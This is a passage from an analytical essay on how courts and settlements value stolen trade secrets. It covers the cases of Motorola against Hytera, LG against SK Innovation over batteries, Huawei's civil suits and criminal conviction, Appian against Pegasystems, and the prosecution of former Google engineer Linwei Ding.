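The stolen technology may not explain the whole 12% price difference, because Hytera's cheaper radios were a different product for different customers. Still, a small difference in price can be a large share of profit. Suppose a radio sells for $500 at a profit of $100, and would sell for $440 without the stolen technology. If it cost the same to make, the profit would fall to $40, so the secrets would account for $60 of the $100.

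The appeals court upheld the trade-secret award without apportionment. Federal law entitled Motorola to whichever was larger, Hytera's profits or Motorola's own lost profits plus any gain to Hytera that those did not cover. Norgle had put Motorola's lost profits at $86.2m. The appeals court allowed Motorola to add the $73.6m in development costs that Hytera had avoided, because Hytera had built a competing product. That made $159.8m. Neither part needed apportioning, and the total exceeded the $135.8m award, so the failure to apportion Hytera's profits had not harmed Hytera. Motorola had not asked for the extra $24m.

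The theft was worth at least the $73.6m in development costs that Hytera avoided and at most the $272.1m it made in profit. The lower figure leaves out the sales Hytera would have missed while it did the work. Its profits averaged about $29m a year, so a two-year delay would raise the full cost of honest development to about $131m, and a seven-year delay would bring it close to $272.1m. The higher part of this range is more plausible, given how long Hytera had already tried without success. It remains unknown how much the secrets contributed to the radios' success, compared with Hytera's dealers and its own engineering.

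### The guilty plea and a second estimate of lost profits

In January 2025 Hytera pleaded guilty to conspiring to steal trade secrets. The plea agreement capped the fine at $60m, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese Telecommunications Company Pleads Guilty to Conspiring To Steal Technology*. Critical Comms' *Hytera pleads guilty to conspiring to steal tech from Motorola* reports that prosecutors had calculated a range of $453.78m to $907.56m under the sentencing guidelines. In March 2026 the judge imposed a fine of $50m, about 11% of the bottom of that range. As in UMC's case, the plea bargain influenced the fine more than any valuation of the technology did.

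The same judge found that the theft had cost Motorola $214m in lost profits, according to the Department of Justice's *Chinese Telecommunications Company Fined $50 Million for Conspiring To Steal Technology* (2026). The $86.2m in the civil case covered only May 2016 to June 2019, or about $27m a year. At that rate, $214m would represent nearly eight years of losses. Hytera sold the radios for about ten years, so the two findings are roughly consistent if Motorola lost fewer sales at the start.

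The $214m is the best estimate of what the theft cost Motorola. It excludes punitive damages and Hytera's profits, and it isn't limited to the years after the 2016 act. But Motorola, like Epic and TriZetto, kept its technology, so the loss is only part of the technology's value to the company.

Despite that finding, Hytera owed no additional restitution. The government had asked for more than $290m, but the judge ruled that Hytera's payments in the civil case already covered it, according to *Hytera Fined $50M For Stealing Motorola Trade Secrets* (Bott, 2026).

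### What Motorola has collected

By 4 July 2026 Hytera had paid $232m towards the civil judgment, according to Motorola Solutions (2026). With interest, costs and legal fees, the original judgment came to $631.6m, so Motorola had collected 37% of it more than six years after the verdict. Two of Hytera's American subsidiaries went bankrupt in 2020.

Hytera also paid $61m in royalties in 2024. Norgle had refused to ban the radios and instead ordered a royalty on sales from July 2019, which the court later set at 100% of Hytera's profits. No company would agree to a licence on those terms, so the royalty is in effect a continuing order to surrender profits. The appeals court told the trial court to reconsider a ban.

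The Critical Communications Review's *Motorola Solutions Recovers $232 Million From Hytera* (2026) adds the royalties to the other payments and concludes that Motorola has recovered nearly half of the original award. But the royalties are for later sales, which the judgment did not cover.

In 2025 the trial court also ordered Hytera to pay for using the secrets and code in its newer radios. Hytera has reported about $116m in royalties on those models but is appealing the order. If the order stands, it would mean Hytera was still making money from technology the engineers took around 2008 about seventeen years later, well beyond the period the jury considered.

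Hytera's probation requires it to pay Motorola $100m in 2026 and the same amount each year until it has paid the judgment in full. If the copyright award falls to about $14m, Hytera would owe roughly $280m before further interest and would finish paying around 2029. The $50m fine is due only after the judgment is paid. Motorola has appealed the sentence.

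## LG v. SK: a battery settlement reached under an import ban

Hytera kept selling its radios while American courts decided what it owed, because the trial judge refused to ban them. The South Korean battery maker SK Innovation, by contrast, faced an import ban. The agency that ruled against it in February 2021 could not award money to its rival, LG Energy Solution, but could bar SK's batteries and their components from the United States for ten years. Two months later, SK agreed to pay LG 2 trillion won, or about $1.8bn. Choi's *LG and SK Step Back* reported that this was thought to be the largest trade-secret settlement in the world.

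SK was then building two factories in Georgia for about $2.6bn, and they could not run without imported components. That investment roughly measures what the ban threatened, so it can help separate the price of escaping the ban from the price of the secrets, which is unusual in such cases.

### Deleted files and a default judgment

In April 2019, LG Chem filed a complaint against SK with the US International Trade Commission (USITC), a federal agency that can block imports made with stolen trade secrets. LG Chem, which later moved its battery business into LG Energy Solution, also sued SK for damages in Delaware. According to Argus Media, LG alleged that SK had hired away dozens of LG employees to get its technology. SK replied that its batteries were of a different and better type, developed through decades of research that had cost more than 1 trillion won.

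The USITC never held a hearing on which account was right, because SK had destroyed too much of the evidence. The USITC's *Commission Opinion*, published in March 2021, describes how a manager in SK's information protection department searched the company's files for "LG" in English, Korean and Chinese in the weeks before the complaint. He then sent team leaders at least 75 lists of documents to delete. One list named 980 documents, and SK later could not find 368 of them. SK called this a routine security inspection, but the deletions continued after it had received LG's complaint. In February 2020 a judge at the agency ruled against SK by default, and the Commission that heads the USITC upheld the decision a year later.

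A default is weak evidence of how much LG technology was in SK's batteries. SK's directors complained that the USITC had not addressed the core issue of the dispute, KED Global reported. They were right, but the omission was SK's own fault.

### A ten-year ban with exceptions

On 10 February 2021 the USITC banned SK from importing batteries and components made with any of 22 LG trade secrets. The length of such a ban is meant to equal the head start gained from the secrets. LG asked for ten years, the agency's staff recommended at least five but fewer than ten, and SK proposed one year.

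LG's expert argued that SK would have had to build a new research team, reset its development and manufacturing processes, test repeatedly and make several series of sample batteries, and that each step depended on the one before. SK's expert thought engineers could work on the secrets in parallel and develop each within a year. The USITC rejected his estimate because it omitted seven of the 22 secrets and started from a list of what LG had discovered, which an honest developer would not have had. It set the ban at ten years, but SK could end it early by showing that it had redeveloped its batteries without the secrets.

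The USITC refused LG's request to ban manufacturing in Georgia as well. It also made exceptions for SK's customers, because they could not quickly find other batteries and an immediate ban would have put American jobs and electric-car production at risk. SK could import components for four years to supply Ford's electric F-150 truck, and for two years to supply Volkswagen's electric cars. Ford and Volkswagen planned to start selling the new vehicles in 2022, so the exceptions would have covered about three years of production for Ford and one for Volkswagen. SK could also import replacement batteries for Kia cars already on the road. The USITC refused to extend Ford's exception to unannounced models, for lack of evidence, and blamed Ford for continuing to seek business with SK after the misconduct became known.

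The USITC's *Notice of the Commission's Final Determination Finding a Violation of Section 337* (2021) records that the agency sent its orders to the president on the day it issued them. President Biden then had 60 days to veto them. A veto would have weakened intellectual property protection, but letting the import ban stand would have hurt his plans for electric cars.

### From 1 trillion and 3 trillion to 2 trillion

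Neither company published its position, so these figures come from press reports. The Asia Business Daily's *LG-SK Battery Dispute Enters New Phase of Resolution* reported that just after the ruling, SK was offering several hundred billion won and LG wanted 2 to 3 trillion. By March, KED Global put LG's demand at about 3 trillion won ($2.7bn) and SK's limit at 1 trillion. Yang and Lee (2021) of Reuters wrote that some estimates of the final settlement had reached 7 trillion won.

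LG justified its demand by the development costs it said SK had avoided. Choi's *LG Proposed to Resume Negotiations First, but SK Did Not Respond* reports that LG's head of legal affairs told reporters LG had spent 5.3 trillion won on research over ten years, and inferred that SK had saved more than 5 trillion. This treats nearly all of LG's research as work that SK escaped, although the case concerned 22 secrets and SK had its own research programme. The estimate may also combine two incompatible assumptions. The USITC chose a ten-year period partly because SK's research department was so small, and a small department would not have spent LG's budget in that time. LG's expert argued that SK would have needed ten years even if it had expanded as fast as practicable. In that case SK would have saved more, but still not the whole of LG's budget.

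LG also pointed to a dispute between two Korean makers of botulinum toxin, the drug in Botox, which had ended in a payment of around 400bn won although the market was less than a tenth the size of that for car batteries. But market size does not show how much a secret contributes to sales. Those companies had also settled after a USITC import ban, so the comparison shows how much a company may pay to escape a ban rather than the value of a secret.

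The two battery makers announced their deal on 11 April, Korean time. Kim (2021) gives the same date as the deadline for a veto of the import ban. In a joint statement published by LG Energy Solution, the companies agreed to drop all their disputes in the United States and Korea and not to bring new claims for ten years. SK would pay 500bn won in 2021, another 500bn in 2022, and royalties on its worldwide battery sales from 2023 until the royalties totalled 1 trillion won.

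The total is exactly halfway between the 1 trillion and 3 trillion won reported in March. Securities analysts had estimated the same amount by August 2020, according to The Asia Business Daily's *LG-SK Battery War in Quagmire*. That was after the default but before the ban, which analysts could already expect. A round figure at the midpoint looks more like a compromise between the two companies than a calculation about batteries.

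The payment settled more than the trade-secret dispute, because LG and SK were also suing each other over patents. On 31 March, a USITC judge had cleared SK of violating the trade law in a case over four LG patents (Jones Day's *SK Innovation defeats request to exclude lithium-ion battery technology in ITC dispute* (2021)). LG therefore entered the last days of bargaining with a strong position on trade secrets but a weaker one on patents.

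### What SK stood to lose

Under the settlement formula, a defendant should pay no more than it expects to lose by continuing to litigate. SK had already lost at the USITC, so its main uncertainty was whether Biden would veto the ban. Let v be the probability that the ban would stand, L what the ban would cost SK, and E the damages SK expected to pay in the Delaware suit. Leaving legal costs aside, the most SK should have paid is v × L + E. The amount the secrets had saved SK may affect E, but it doesn't affect v × L.

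A first estimate of L is the $2.6bn cost of the Georgia plants. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *US EV Battery Battle Settlement* predicted that the ban would have forced SK to close the first plant and stop building the second. The $1.8bn settlement is 69% of that cost. If L was $2.6bn and SK expected to pay no damages, settling made sense only if SK thought the ban had at least a 69% chance of surviving. If it expected to pay $0.5bn in damages, a 50% chance would have been enough.

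The table shows the most SK should have paid just to escape the ban. The $1.3bn row assumes that SK could have saved or recovered half of its investment, and the $5bn row assumes that SK expected large profits from the American market.

| Cost of the ban to SK (L) | 50% chance that it stands | 75% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.3bn | $0.65bn | $0.98bn | $1.24bn |
| $2.6bn | $1.30bn | $1.95bn | $2.47bn |
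| $5.0bn | $2.50bn | $3.75bn | $4.75bn |

LG's demand of $2.7bn was slightly more than the cost of both plants. SK could reasonably have accepted it only if SK expected to lose more than its investment or to pay damages as well. The most that SK should have been willing to pay rose as April passed without a veto. This fits its reported offers, which rose from several hundred billion won in February to 1 trillion in March and 2 trillion in April.

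But plant investment is only a rough guide to L, because the money SK had already spent was gone whether or not the ban stood. The ban would have cost SK the plants' future earnings, less any spending it could still cancel and anything it could get for the buildings and machines. If SK expected the plants only to earn back their cost, L was the part of the $2.6bn already spent, which was less than the whole because the second plant was unfinished. If it expected them to open up a growing market, L could have been much larger. SK On, the company that later took over SK's battery business, received $202m in American tax credits in 2024, according to S&P Global (2025). A law passed in 2022 created those credits, so they cannot explain the price agreed in 2021, but they show how hard L was to forecast.

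SK's share price suggests that the company paid less than the most it would have been willing to pay. On the first trading day after the deal, SK's shares rose 15% and LG Chem's rose 1%, even though SK had just agreed to pay 2 trillion won. Investors evidently thought SK was better off than they had expected. Part of the rise may have been relief that the price was not 7 trillion won, so it does not measure the cost of the ban alone.

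SK's willingness to pay also casts doubt on its claim that it could have replaced the secrets within a year. If it could, it would have finished before the exceptions for Ford and Volkswagen ran out, and the ban would have done it little harm. SK would then have had little reason to pay $1.8bn, or to threaten to abandon Georgia, as it did in March. LG made a similar argument at the USITC, saying that if SK needed only a year, it could have agreed to stop using the secrets and replaced them while the case was still going on.

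The payment has other possible explanations. SK would have had to persuade the USITC that its new batteries did not use LG's secrets, after destroying records that might have helped. Ford said that carmakers choose a battery supplier about four years before a vehicle goes on sale, so SK could have lost the next round of contracts after even a short period of doubt. The payment is therefore fair evidence that SK did not expect to escape the ban quickly, but weaker evidence that the secrets were hard to replace.

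### Whether the royalties put a price on continued use

The terms can also support the opposite reading, that LG sold SK permission to keep using its technology. Half of the payment depends on SK's sales, as in an ordinary licence. LG promised not to sue for ten years, the same length as the ban, and in June 2021 the USITC's *Notice of Commission Decision to Institute a Rescission Proceeding* (2021) permanently lifted the orders. Uber, by contrast, received no right to use Waymo's technology in return for its payment.

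SK's own arguments lend this reading some support. When the USITC had to set a bond for imports during the veto period, SK proposed 4% of their value as a reasonable royalty, apparently based on a partnership that LG and Volkswagen had discussed but never concluded. SK's order book in early 2021 was about 70 trillion won, so a 4% royalty on it would be 2.8 trillion won. The settlement was 2 trillion won, or 2.9% of the order book, which is within the range of an ordinary licence fee by the standard SK had proposed. But SK was arguing for a low bond, and the USITC found the evidence inadequate and set the bond at 100%. The order book also covered worldwide sales, not just US imports.

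The royalty also differs from an ordinary licence fee, which rises in proportion to sales. Hwang (2021), in *SK Inno "LG Settlement Lump Sum Pre-recognized at 1 Trillion Won"*, reported SK's explanation that the royalties would be worth 1 trillion won in 2023 money. Higher sales would thus make SK pay sooner without increasing the total. The royalty also applies to all of SK's battery sales, whether or not the batteries use LG's technology.

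The press reported a rate of about 1.5%. Choi explains in *LG "Recognition of Intellectual Property Rights"* that the companies did not disclose the rate and that this figure was inferred from the order book, since 1.5% of 70 trillion won is just over 1 trillion won. The figure is therefore not independent evidence of what the technology was worth.

A simpler explanation for the royalties is that SK needed time to pay. Its first Georgia plant was still making prototypes, and SK had argued that it could not afford trillions of won before the plant turned a profit. It had also offered LG shares in a subsidiary that made battery separators. Letting SK pay half out of later sales helped it reach a total that LG would accept.

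Even if the payment was a licence fee, SK agreed to it from a weak bargaining position. A reasonable royalty is based on a hypothetical negotiation, which here would have taken place in 2017, when, according to the USITC, the misappropriation began. SK did not start building in Georgia until 2019, so in 2017 it could have refused a high price and developed its own process, bought technology elsewhere or stayed out of the American market. By 2021 refusing would have put the Georgia plants at risk, so LG could demand a price that reflected SK's potential losses on the plants as well as the value of the secrets.

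The import ban explains the size of SK's payment better than the value of LG's technology does, but the evidence doesn't prove it. Deciding between the two with confidence would require SK's internal forecasts for Georgia, its estimate of the chance of a veto, and the cost of redesigning its batteries. If SK expected a ban to cost it several billion dollars, and a redesign was cheap but slow to win approval, it was paying to keep its factories open. If a redesign would have cost about as much as the settlement, the payment was close to the value of continuing to use the technology.

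LG's earlier licence terms would be just as useful. In May 2020, nine months before the ban, Ford told the USITC that LG's demands for a licence had not been "commercially reasonable", but the public version of the opinion gives no figure. A demand near 2 trillion won at that stage would suggest the ban added little to the settlement price, although SK was already in default. The settlement contract might also show whether SK could stop paying royalties if it proved it no longer used the secrets. If it had to pay regardless, the royalties were instalments of a fixed sum.

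## Huawei and Pegasystems: findings of theft with little or no money

SK paid $1.8bn although no court had examined how much of LG's technology was in its batteries. By contrast, juries in Seattle and Texas found that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, had misappropriated trade secrets, but awarded the owners nothing for them. In November 2026 a third jury convicted Huawei of conspiring to steal secrets, after hearing evidence about both thefts. Pegasystems, an American software company, at first owed $2.04bn for spying on a competitor, but two higher courts ruled that the trial judge had put the burden of proof on the wrong side. Rules about proof explain much of the difference between an award of nothing and one of $2.04bn.

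### The conviction in Brooklyn

On 24 November 2026 a federal jury found Huawei guilty on 10 of 12 counts, including conspiracy to steal trade secrets, bank fraud and violating American sanctions on Iran. The jury also convicted three subsidiaries, two of them American, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations* (2026). It acquitted Huawei of racketeering conspiracy, the most serious charge, and of conspiring to obstruct justice. Huawei plans to appeal.

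Prosecutors described a series of thefts over more than twenty years. They said that Huawei had sold routers containing source code copied from Cisco, that someone working for Huawei had slipped into a competitor's trade-show booth to photograph its circuits, and that another worker had taken a robotic arm from a T-Mobile laboratory (Sisak and Neumeister, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei is guilty of conspiracy to steal trade secrets*). Jurors also heard that Huawei had hired a professor to get access to a circuit board developed by CNEX Labs, a chip start-up (Pulliam and Parsons, 2026, *The Huawei Verdict*). The other companies named as victims include Motorola Solutions, Fujitsu and Quintel. Huawei's lawyer answered that much of the material was already public, and that the company had recalled the routers in the United States when it discovered the copied code.

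A conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, so jurors could convict without deciding what the secrets were worth or telling the court which of the alleged thefts they believed had happened.

Judge Ann Donnelly is due to sentence the companies on 14 September 2027. They face fines, restitution and forfeiture of criminal proceeds, which could total billions of dollars, according to Sisak and Neumeister. That total would also cover the bank fraud and the sanctions violations, so it would not be a good measure of the technology's value.

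The fine for the trade-secret count could be more informative, because its maximum can depend on the research costs that Huawei avoided. When prosecutors expanded the charges in 2020, they said the stolen technology had let Huawei cut those costs and avoid delays, according to ExecutiveGov's *Huawei Indicted on Racketeering Conspiracy, Trade Secret Theft*. UMC and Hytera limited their fines through plea deals, but Huawei went to trial, so Donnelly may have to decide on a value herself.

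Restitution has to match the victims' losses. In the older civil suits, T-Mobile and CNEX asked juries to compensate them for the thefts, and neither jury found a loss. Those findings do not bind the criminal court, but they suggest that restitution to these two companies could be small, perhaps no more than the cost of helping the investigation, which is what Waymo and Google received from Levandowski.

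### T-Mobile's robot

T-Mobile used a robot nicknamed Tappy, which imitated the touch of a human finger, to test phones before selling them. In 2014 it sued Huawei, one of its phone suppliers, alleging that Huawei had sent an engineer to photograph the robot and that another employee, caught on camera, had taken a piece of it and sent the specifications to colleagues. Huawei built its own testing robot. The company's lawyers said this robot was meant to reproduce T-Mobile's strict tests and improve Huawei's phones, and that anyone could learn a lot about Tappy from patent applications and promotional videos.

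At the end of the trial, in May 2017, T-Mobile asked for about $502m. The technology news site GeekWire breaks this down into $8.2m in lost profits, $159.6m as a reasonable royalty and about $334m in punitive damages. The jury found that Huawei had misappropriated the secret, but not wilfully and maliciously, which ruled out the punitive damages. It also found that T-Mobile had lost nothing through the misappropriation. It awarded T-Mobile $4.8m, all for breach of contract.

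T-Mobile attributed the $8.2m in lost profits to its decision to stop selling Huawei's phones. The claim had an obvious weakness because that decision was T-Mobile's response to the theft, not a result of Huawei using the robot's design. T-Mobile still had Tappy, and it had no robot sales to lose because it used the robot for its own testing.

The royalty demanded was more than 19 times the claimed loss. A phone maker in Huawei's position could have refused that price and designed its own robot, starting from the patents and videos. The figure is hard to believe unless designing one would have cost something like $160m or taken so long that Huawei lost valuable orders. But the jurors could have chosen a smaller royalty, so the size of the demand does not fully explain why they awarded none.

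T-Mobile might also have claimed some of Huawei's profits, but the $502m included nothing for them. Two weeks before the verdict, Judge Richard Jones, in *T-Mobile USA Inc v. Huawei Device USA Inc et al*, refused to let jurors see a revenue figure of $30bn. He ruled that T-Mobile first had to identify sales that were due to the misappropriation. Huawei would then have to show which part of those sales had other causes. T-Mobile would have struggled to identify such sales. A better testing robot may have made Huawei's phones slightly more reliable, but few customers are likely to have chosen a phone for that reason, and nobody could identify those who did.

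The contract award avoided these difficulties, because Huawei had promised to protect what it learned from T-Mobile. Pulliam and Parsons point out that breach of contract can be easier to prove than misappropriation. It is still unclear what the $4.8m paid for. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Judgment in a Civil Case* (2017) gives only a total, and the jury had found that the theft caused no loss. The jurors may have been compensating T-Mobile for other breaches, or may have wanted to give it something. Either way, the award is poor evidence of what the robot was worth.

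T-Mobile asked for a new trial with different jury instructions and for more than $18m in legal fees and costs, nearly four times what it had won, according to Law360's *T-Mobile USA Inc v. Huawei Device USA Inc et al*.

### CNEX's counterclaim

In December 2017 Huawei sued the start-up CNEX and its co-founder Ronnie Huang, a former Huawei employee, for stealing secrets about solid-state storage. Winston & Strawn's *Another Stain, Albeit an Inexpensive One, on Huawei’s Trade Secret Practices* (2019) reports that Huawei wanted at least $85.7m and the rights to CNEX's chip technology. CNEX countersued for $24.5m, alleging that a Huawei employee had posed as a customer and that Huawei had obtained CNEX's designs through a research project at Xiamen University.

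In June 2019 a federal jury in Texas rejected Huawei's claims of theft, found that Huawei had misappropriated CNEX's secrets, and awarded neither side damages. It also found that Huang had broken his contract with Huawei by not disclosing his patent applications, but that the breach had not harmed Huawei.

The jurors saw no loss to CNEX and no gain to Huawei. Orrick reports that they found Huawei's actions had caused CNEX no material harm, and Winston & Strawn adds that Huawei had no revenue or profits from the misconduct. CNEX had based its claim on lost revenue and delays in development. It also accused Huawei of using the courts to bully it, but any delay from fighting the lawsuit would not have been a loss from the theft.

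### How Appian won $2.04bn

Appian and Pegasystems sell competing software that lets businesses automate office processes with little programming. In 2012 Pegasystems hired Youyong Zou, a developer at a government contractor that used Appian's product, and called him its "spy" in internal messages. According to Justice Wesley Russell's opinion in *Appian Corporation v. Pegasystems* (2026), Zou recorded videos of himself using Appian's software, gave presentations at Pegasystems' headquarters and passed on confidential documents. Pegasystems staff spent hours blurring his name in the videos. Appian's experts traced five improvements in Pegasystems' software to him and listed seven weaknesses in Appian's product that he had revealed to Pegasystems. One Pegasystems employee wrote, "We should never lose against Appian!" Appian later hired the manager who had recruited Zou, and in 2020 that manager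 told Appian what had happened.

In May 2022, after a seven-week trial in Fairfax County, Virginia, a jury awarded Appian $2,036,860,045 from Pegasystems and $5,000 from Zou. A separate claim against Pegasystems under Virginia's computer-crime law brought $1, which Appian had accepted, according to a statement by Pegasystems.

The $2.04bn was meant to represent Pegasystems' unjust enrichment. The judge had told jurors that Appian needed to prove only Pegasystems' sales. Pegasystems then had to prove which sales were not due to the secrets and which expenses should be deducted, and it would owe the rest.

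The judge also stopped Pegasystems from presenting most of its rebuttal. Before the trial, Appian had asked for Pegasystems' revenue from each version of the disputed software. Pegasystems objected that the question was too broad, said it kept no records by version, and supplied company-wide accounts. The judge took this to mean that all of the revenue came from the disputed software, so Pegasystems' chief executive could not testify that more than half of it came from other products, where the two companies did not compete.

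If profits were spread in the same way as revenue, that testimony could have cut the award by more than $1bn. Appian had contrary evidence, because Pegasystems' finance chief had said that the platform brought in at least 90% of revenue. That would have limited the reduction to about $200m, but the jury had no chance to choose between the two accounts.

According to Russell's opinion, the two companies competed directly just over 200 times between 2013 and 2021, which also makes the $2.04bn award look too high. Even if Pegasystems had won every contest because of Zou, it would have needed about $10m in profit from each to reach that sum. This is only a rough check, because copied features may also have helped Pegasystems win customers who never considered Appian, but it would take a very large number of them to justify the award.

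### Why two courts rejected the award

In July 2024 the Court of Appeals of Virginia ordered a new trial, holding that the instruction had relieved Appian of its duty to prove that the theft caused the gain. The court wrote that the error had increased the likelihood of "a runaway damages verdict that had no correlation to proximate ...", in a passage quoted by Mondaq, a legal publisher.

The Supreme Court of Virginia upheld that decision on 8 January 2026. Russell started from the old rule that a plaintiff must prove both the harm and its cause, which Virginia's judges may not change unless the legislature plainly intends it. Appian argued that the legislature had changed the rule by adopting the Uniform Trade Secrets Act. But Virginia had altered the model text to allow a royalty if the owner "is unable to prove a greater amount of damages by other methods", and that wording makes sense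 only if the owner has to prove damages.

Both courts agreed that the evidence was strong enough for a jury to find misappropriation. The retrial will still reopen that question because the trial judge made other mistakes. The judge barred Pegasystems from showing jurors its own software after the laptop supplied to Appian before the trial stopped working. The judge also wrongly told jurors to ignore the number of people with access to Appian's product, which included nearly 45,000 registrations on its online forum. According to *Appian-Pega lawsuit gets Fairfax retrial* (Andrews, 2026), the case is back in Fairfax County with a new judge, who was due to hold a first conference in May 2026.

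### Who pays for what nobody can prove

The trial judges in the T-Mobile and Appian cases relied on the same comment in the *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition*, an influential summary of American law, but differed over when the burden of proof shifts to the defendant. In the T-Mobile case, Judge Jones required the owner to connect the sales to the secret first, so Huawei's $30bn in sales stayed out of the trial. The jury instruction in the Appian case, in Virginia, did not require this, and all of Pegasystems' sales were admitted.

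Apportioning a defendant's profit usually leaves a part that neither side can explain, and the burden of proof determines who gets it. Let P be the defendant's total profit, s the share that the evidence ties to the secret, and u the unexplained share. The award is s × P if the owner has the burden of proof and (s + u) × P if the defendant has it.

Suppose a software company makes $2,000m in profit. Its records show that $1,000m came from unrelated products, and emails show that stolen information won it contracts that earned $50m. The other $950m came from customers whose reasons for buying are unknown.

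| Rule | Award |
|---|---|
| The owner must prove what the secret earned | $50m |
| The defendant must prove what it did not earn | $1,000m |
| The same, but the defendant may not show its records | $2,000m |

Pegasystems was in the position described in the last row of the table. When the case is retried, Appian may be in the position described in the first row, where it could still seek a royalty if it cannot prove much.

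Harvey Perlman, a law professor who helped write the *Restatement*, defended shifting the burden of proof in a brief to Virginia's Supreme Court. He argued that an owner can seldom see enough of a competitor's finances to prove its exact gain, so the burden belongs with the party best able to produce the evidence. Appian made the same point in 2024 and added that Pegasystems had argued for this rule in a trade-secret case of its own. Russell called Perlman's argument cogent but left the choice to the legislature.

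The argument is convincing for facts in the defendant's files, such as revenue by product, but much weaker for why customers bought, which the defendant may not know either. Putting that burden on the defendant makes the award grow with the size of its business, regardless of how much the secret contributed. A start-up that had hired the same spy and copied the same five features would have owed a small fraction of $2.04bn.

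Each rule biases the award in a known direction, which at least helps anyone trying to infer the secret's value. The award is closer to an upper limit on the profit due to the secret when the defendant has the burden of proof, and closer to a lower limit, which can easily be zero, when the owner has it.

### Worthless, unused or unmeasured

The juries that found misappropriation of T-Mobile's and CNEX's secrets accepted that the information had some actual or potential economic value. Russell drew a similar inference from Pegasystems' behaviour, reasoning that a company would hardly hire a spy to get worthless information. The same reasoning could apply to a Huawei employee who took part of a robot. But people take risks for information before they know what it contains, and the value may have been slight. If the patents and videos revealed most of how Tappy worked, only the remainder was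 secret.

Huawei had earned nothing from CNEX's technology by the time of the trial, and CNEX still had it. The result might have been different if the trial had taken place a few years later and Huawei had by then released a competing product, as Hytera did using Motorola's code.

Tappy is harder to classify. Huawei built a robot to reproduce T-Mobile's tests, so it probably got some use out of what its engineers learned, but the benefit was better-tested phones rather than measurable sales. Huawei's savings on designing the robot would have been a more natural measure, though probably a modest one. T-Mobile's final demand did not include such savings, and neither did the losses for which CNEX sought $24.5m. An owner can win damages based on saved development costs even when the thief has sold nothing, as PPG did over its aircraft-window plastic. The two awards of zero may therefore be due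 as much to what the owners asked for as to what Huawei took.

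## United States v. Ding: Google's AI infrastructure secrets

Juries in Huawei's civil trials found theft but no loss. A criminal court in San Francisco faced the same problem in 2026 when it sentenced Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, for stealing designs for the supercomputers Google uses to train its AI models. Ding had told Chinese investors that he could copy Google's system, but he never built anything with the designs. He was the first person an American jury convicted of economic espionage involving AI, though the judge later set aside that part of the verdict. The largest sum the court ordered him to pay was about $189,000.

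### What Ding took

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on its AI data centres. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied text and screenshots from internal documents into the notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* puts the total at 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages. Prosecutors treated 105 of them, totalling 2,425 pages, as trade secrets and sorted them into seven categories.

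The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* describes the stolen trade secrets. Some covered Google's Tensor Processing Units, the chips it designs for AI, and its systems of graphics processing units, the more widely used alternative. Others covered the software that lets the chips exchange data, the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer, and a custom network card for moving data quickly between machines.

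All seven categories concerned how Google designs, builds and connects its chips, so none consisted of model weights. Running a finished model takes only its stolen weights and enough computing power, but someone with Ding's documents would still have to obtain the chips, build the data centre and train a model.

While copying the files, Ding was also looking for work in China. The Wire China, whose reporter attended the trial, reports that Rongshu, a Beijing start-up, offered to make him chief technology officer in June 2022. He and its chairman planned a supercomputer business, but Ding left in April 2023 and founded his own company, Zhisuan. That November he presented it to investors in Beijing and proposed, on one slide, to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. Google heard about the presentation in late December, and the FBI searched his home on 6 January 2024.

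### Were the documents worth anything on their own?

Ding's lawyers argued at the trial in January 2026 that the documents had little value apart from everything else Google owned. His lawyer Lora Krsulich told the jury that taking them was like taking "a single puzzle piece" and calling it valuable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). She said the value came from the billions of dollars Google had put into AI infrastructure, and that much of the technology was already public in Google's patents. Steve Novak, a defence expert, testified that he found it "very implausible" that anyone could use the 105 documents to replicate even parts of the system.

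Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reported that the prosecution's experts thought the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that had taken Google more than ten years and millions of dollars.

These two arguments are about different costs. A thief who has the designs for a supercomputer must still pay for the chips and the buildings, so the billions Google spent are not an avoided cost. The documents could save only some of the design work, which is worth nothing to someone who can't afford to build the supercomputer. The defence was right about Ding, who had two full-time employees and no supercomputer.

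But the documents could still have been valuable to some companies. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, some of the chip designs were meant to give Google an edge over its cloud rivals Amazon and Microsoft and to reduce its reliance on the chipmaker Nvidia. A company spending billions on AI data centres might have paid a great deal to shorten its design work. It would have had no reason to pay for what it could learn from the patents, or perhaps for what had already leaked, since more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of the documents.

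The jury deliberated for less than three hours and convicted Ding on all 14 counts, seven of theft and seven of economic espionage. Each category of trade secrets had one count of each kind, so the jurors must have found at least one valuable secret in every category. But the law requires only some actual or potential value, so the verdict would have been the same whether the documents were worth thousands of dollars or billions.

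### Why the espionage convictions fell

Judge Vince Chhabria left the theft convictions in place. In June 2026 he wrote of "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of the economic espionage counts, which also require that the thief intend or know that the crime will benefit a foreign government.

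Ding finished uploading the files in April 2023, but prosecutors' evidence of his dealings with Chinese state bodies came from that September onwards. Chhabria wrote in the order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) that by then Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government", but that did not show what he had wanted in April.

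The acquittal cut the maximum combined fine Ding faced from $36.75m to $1.75m, although the technology was the same. Each espionage count carried a fine of up to $5m, and each theft count a fine of up to $250,000.

### Loss when nobody used the secret

Prosecutors asked the court to base the sentence on the loss Ding intended. Ding's lawyers answered that Google had suffered no actual loss and that prosecutors could not show he had intended any. They proposed three months of home confinement and no restitution, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026).

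The defence had a strong argument about actual loss, because prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the documents to anyone. Google therefore kept the technology and its exclusive use, and the theft did not change whatever advantage the designs gave it over Amazon and Microsoft.

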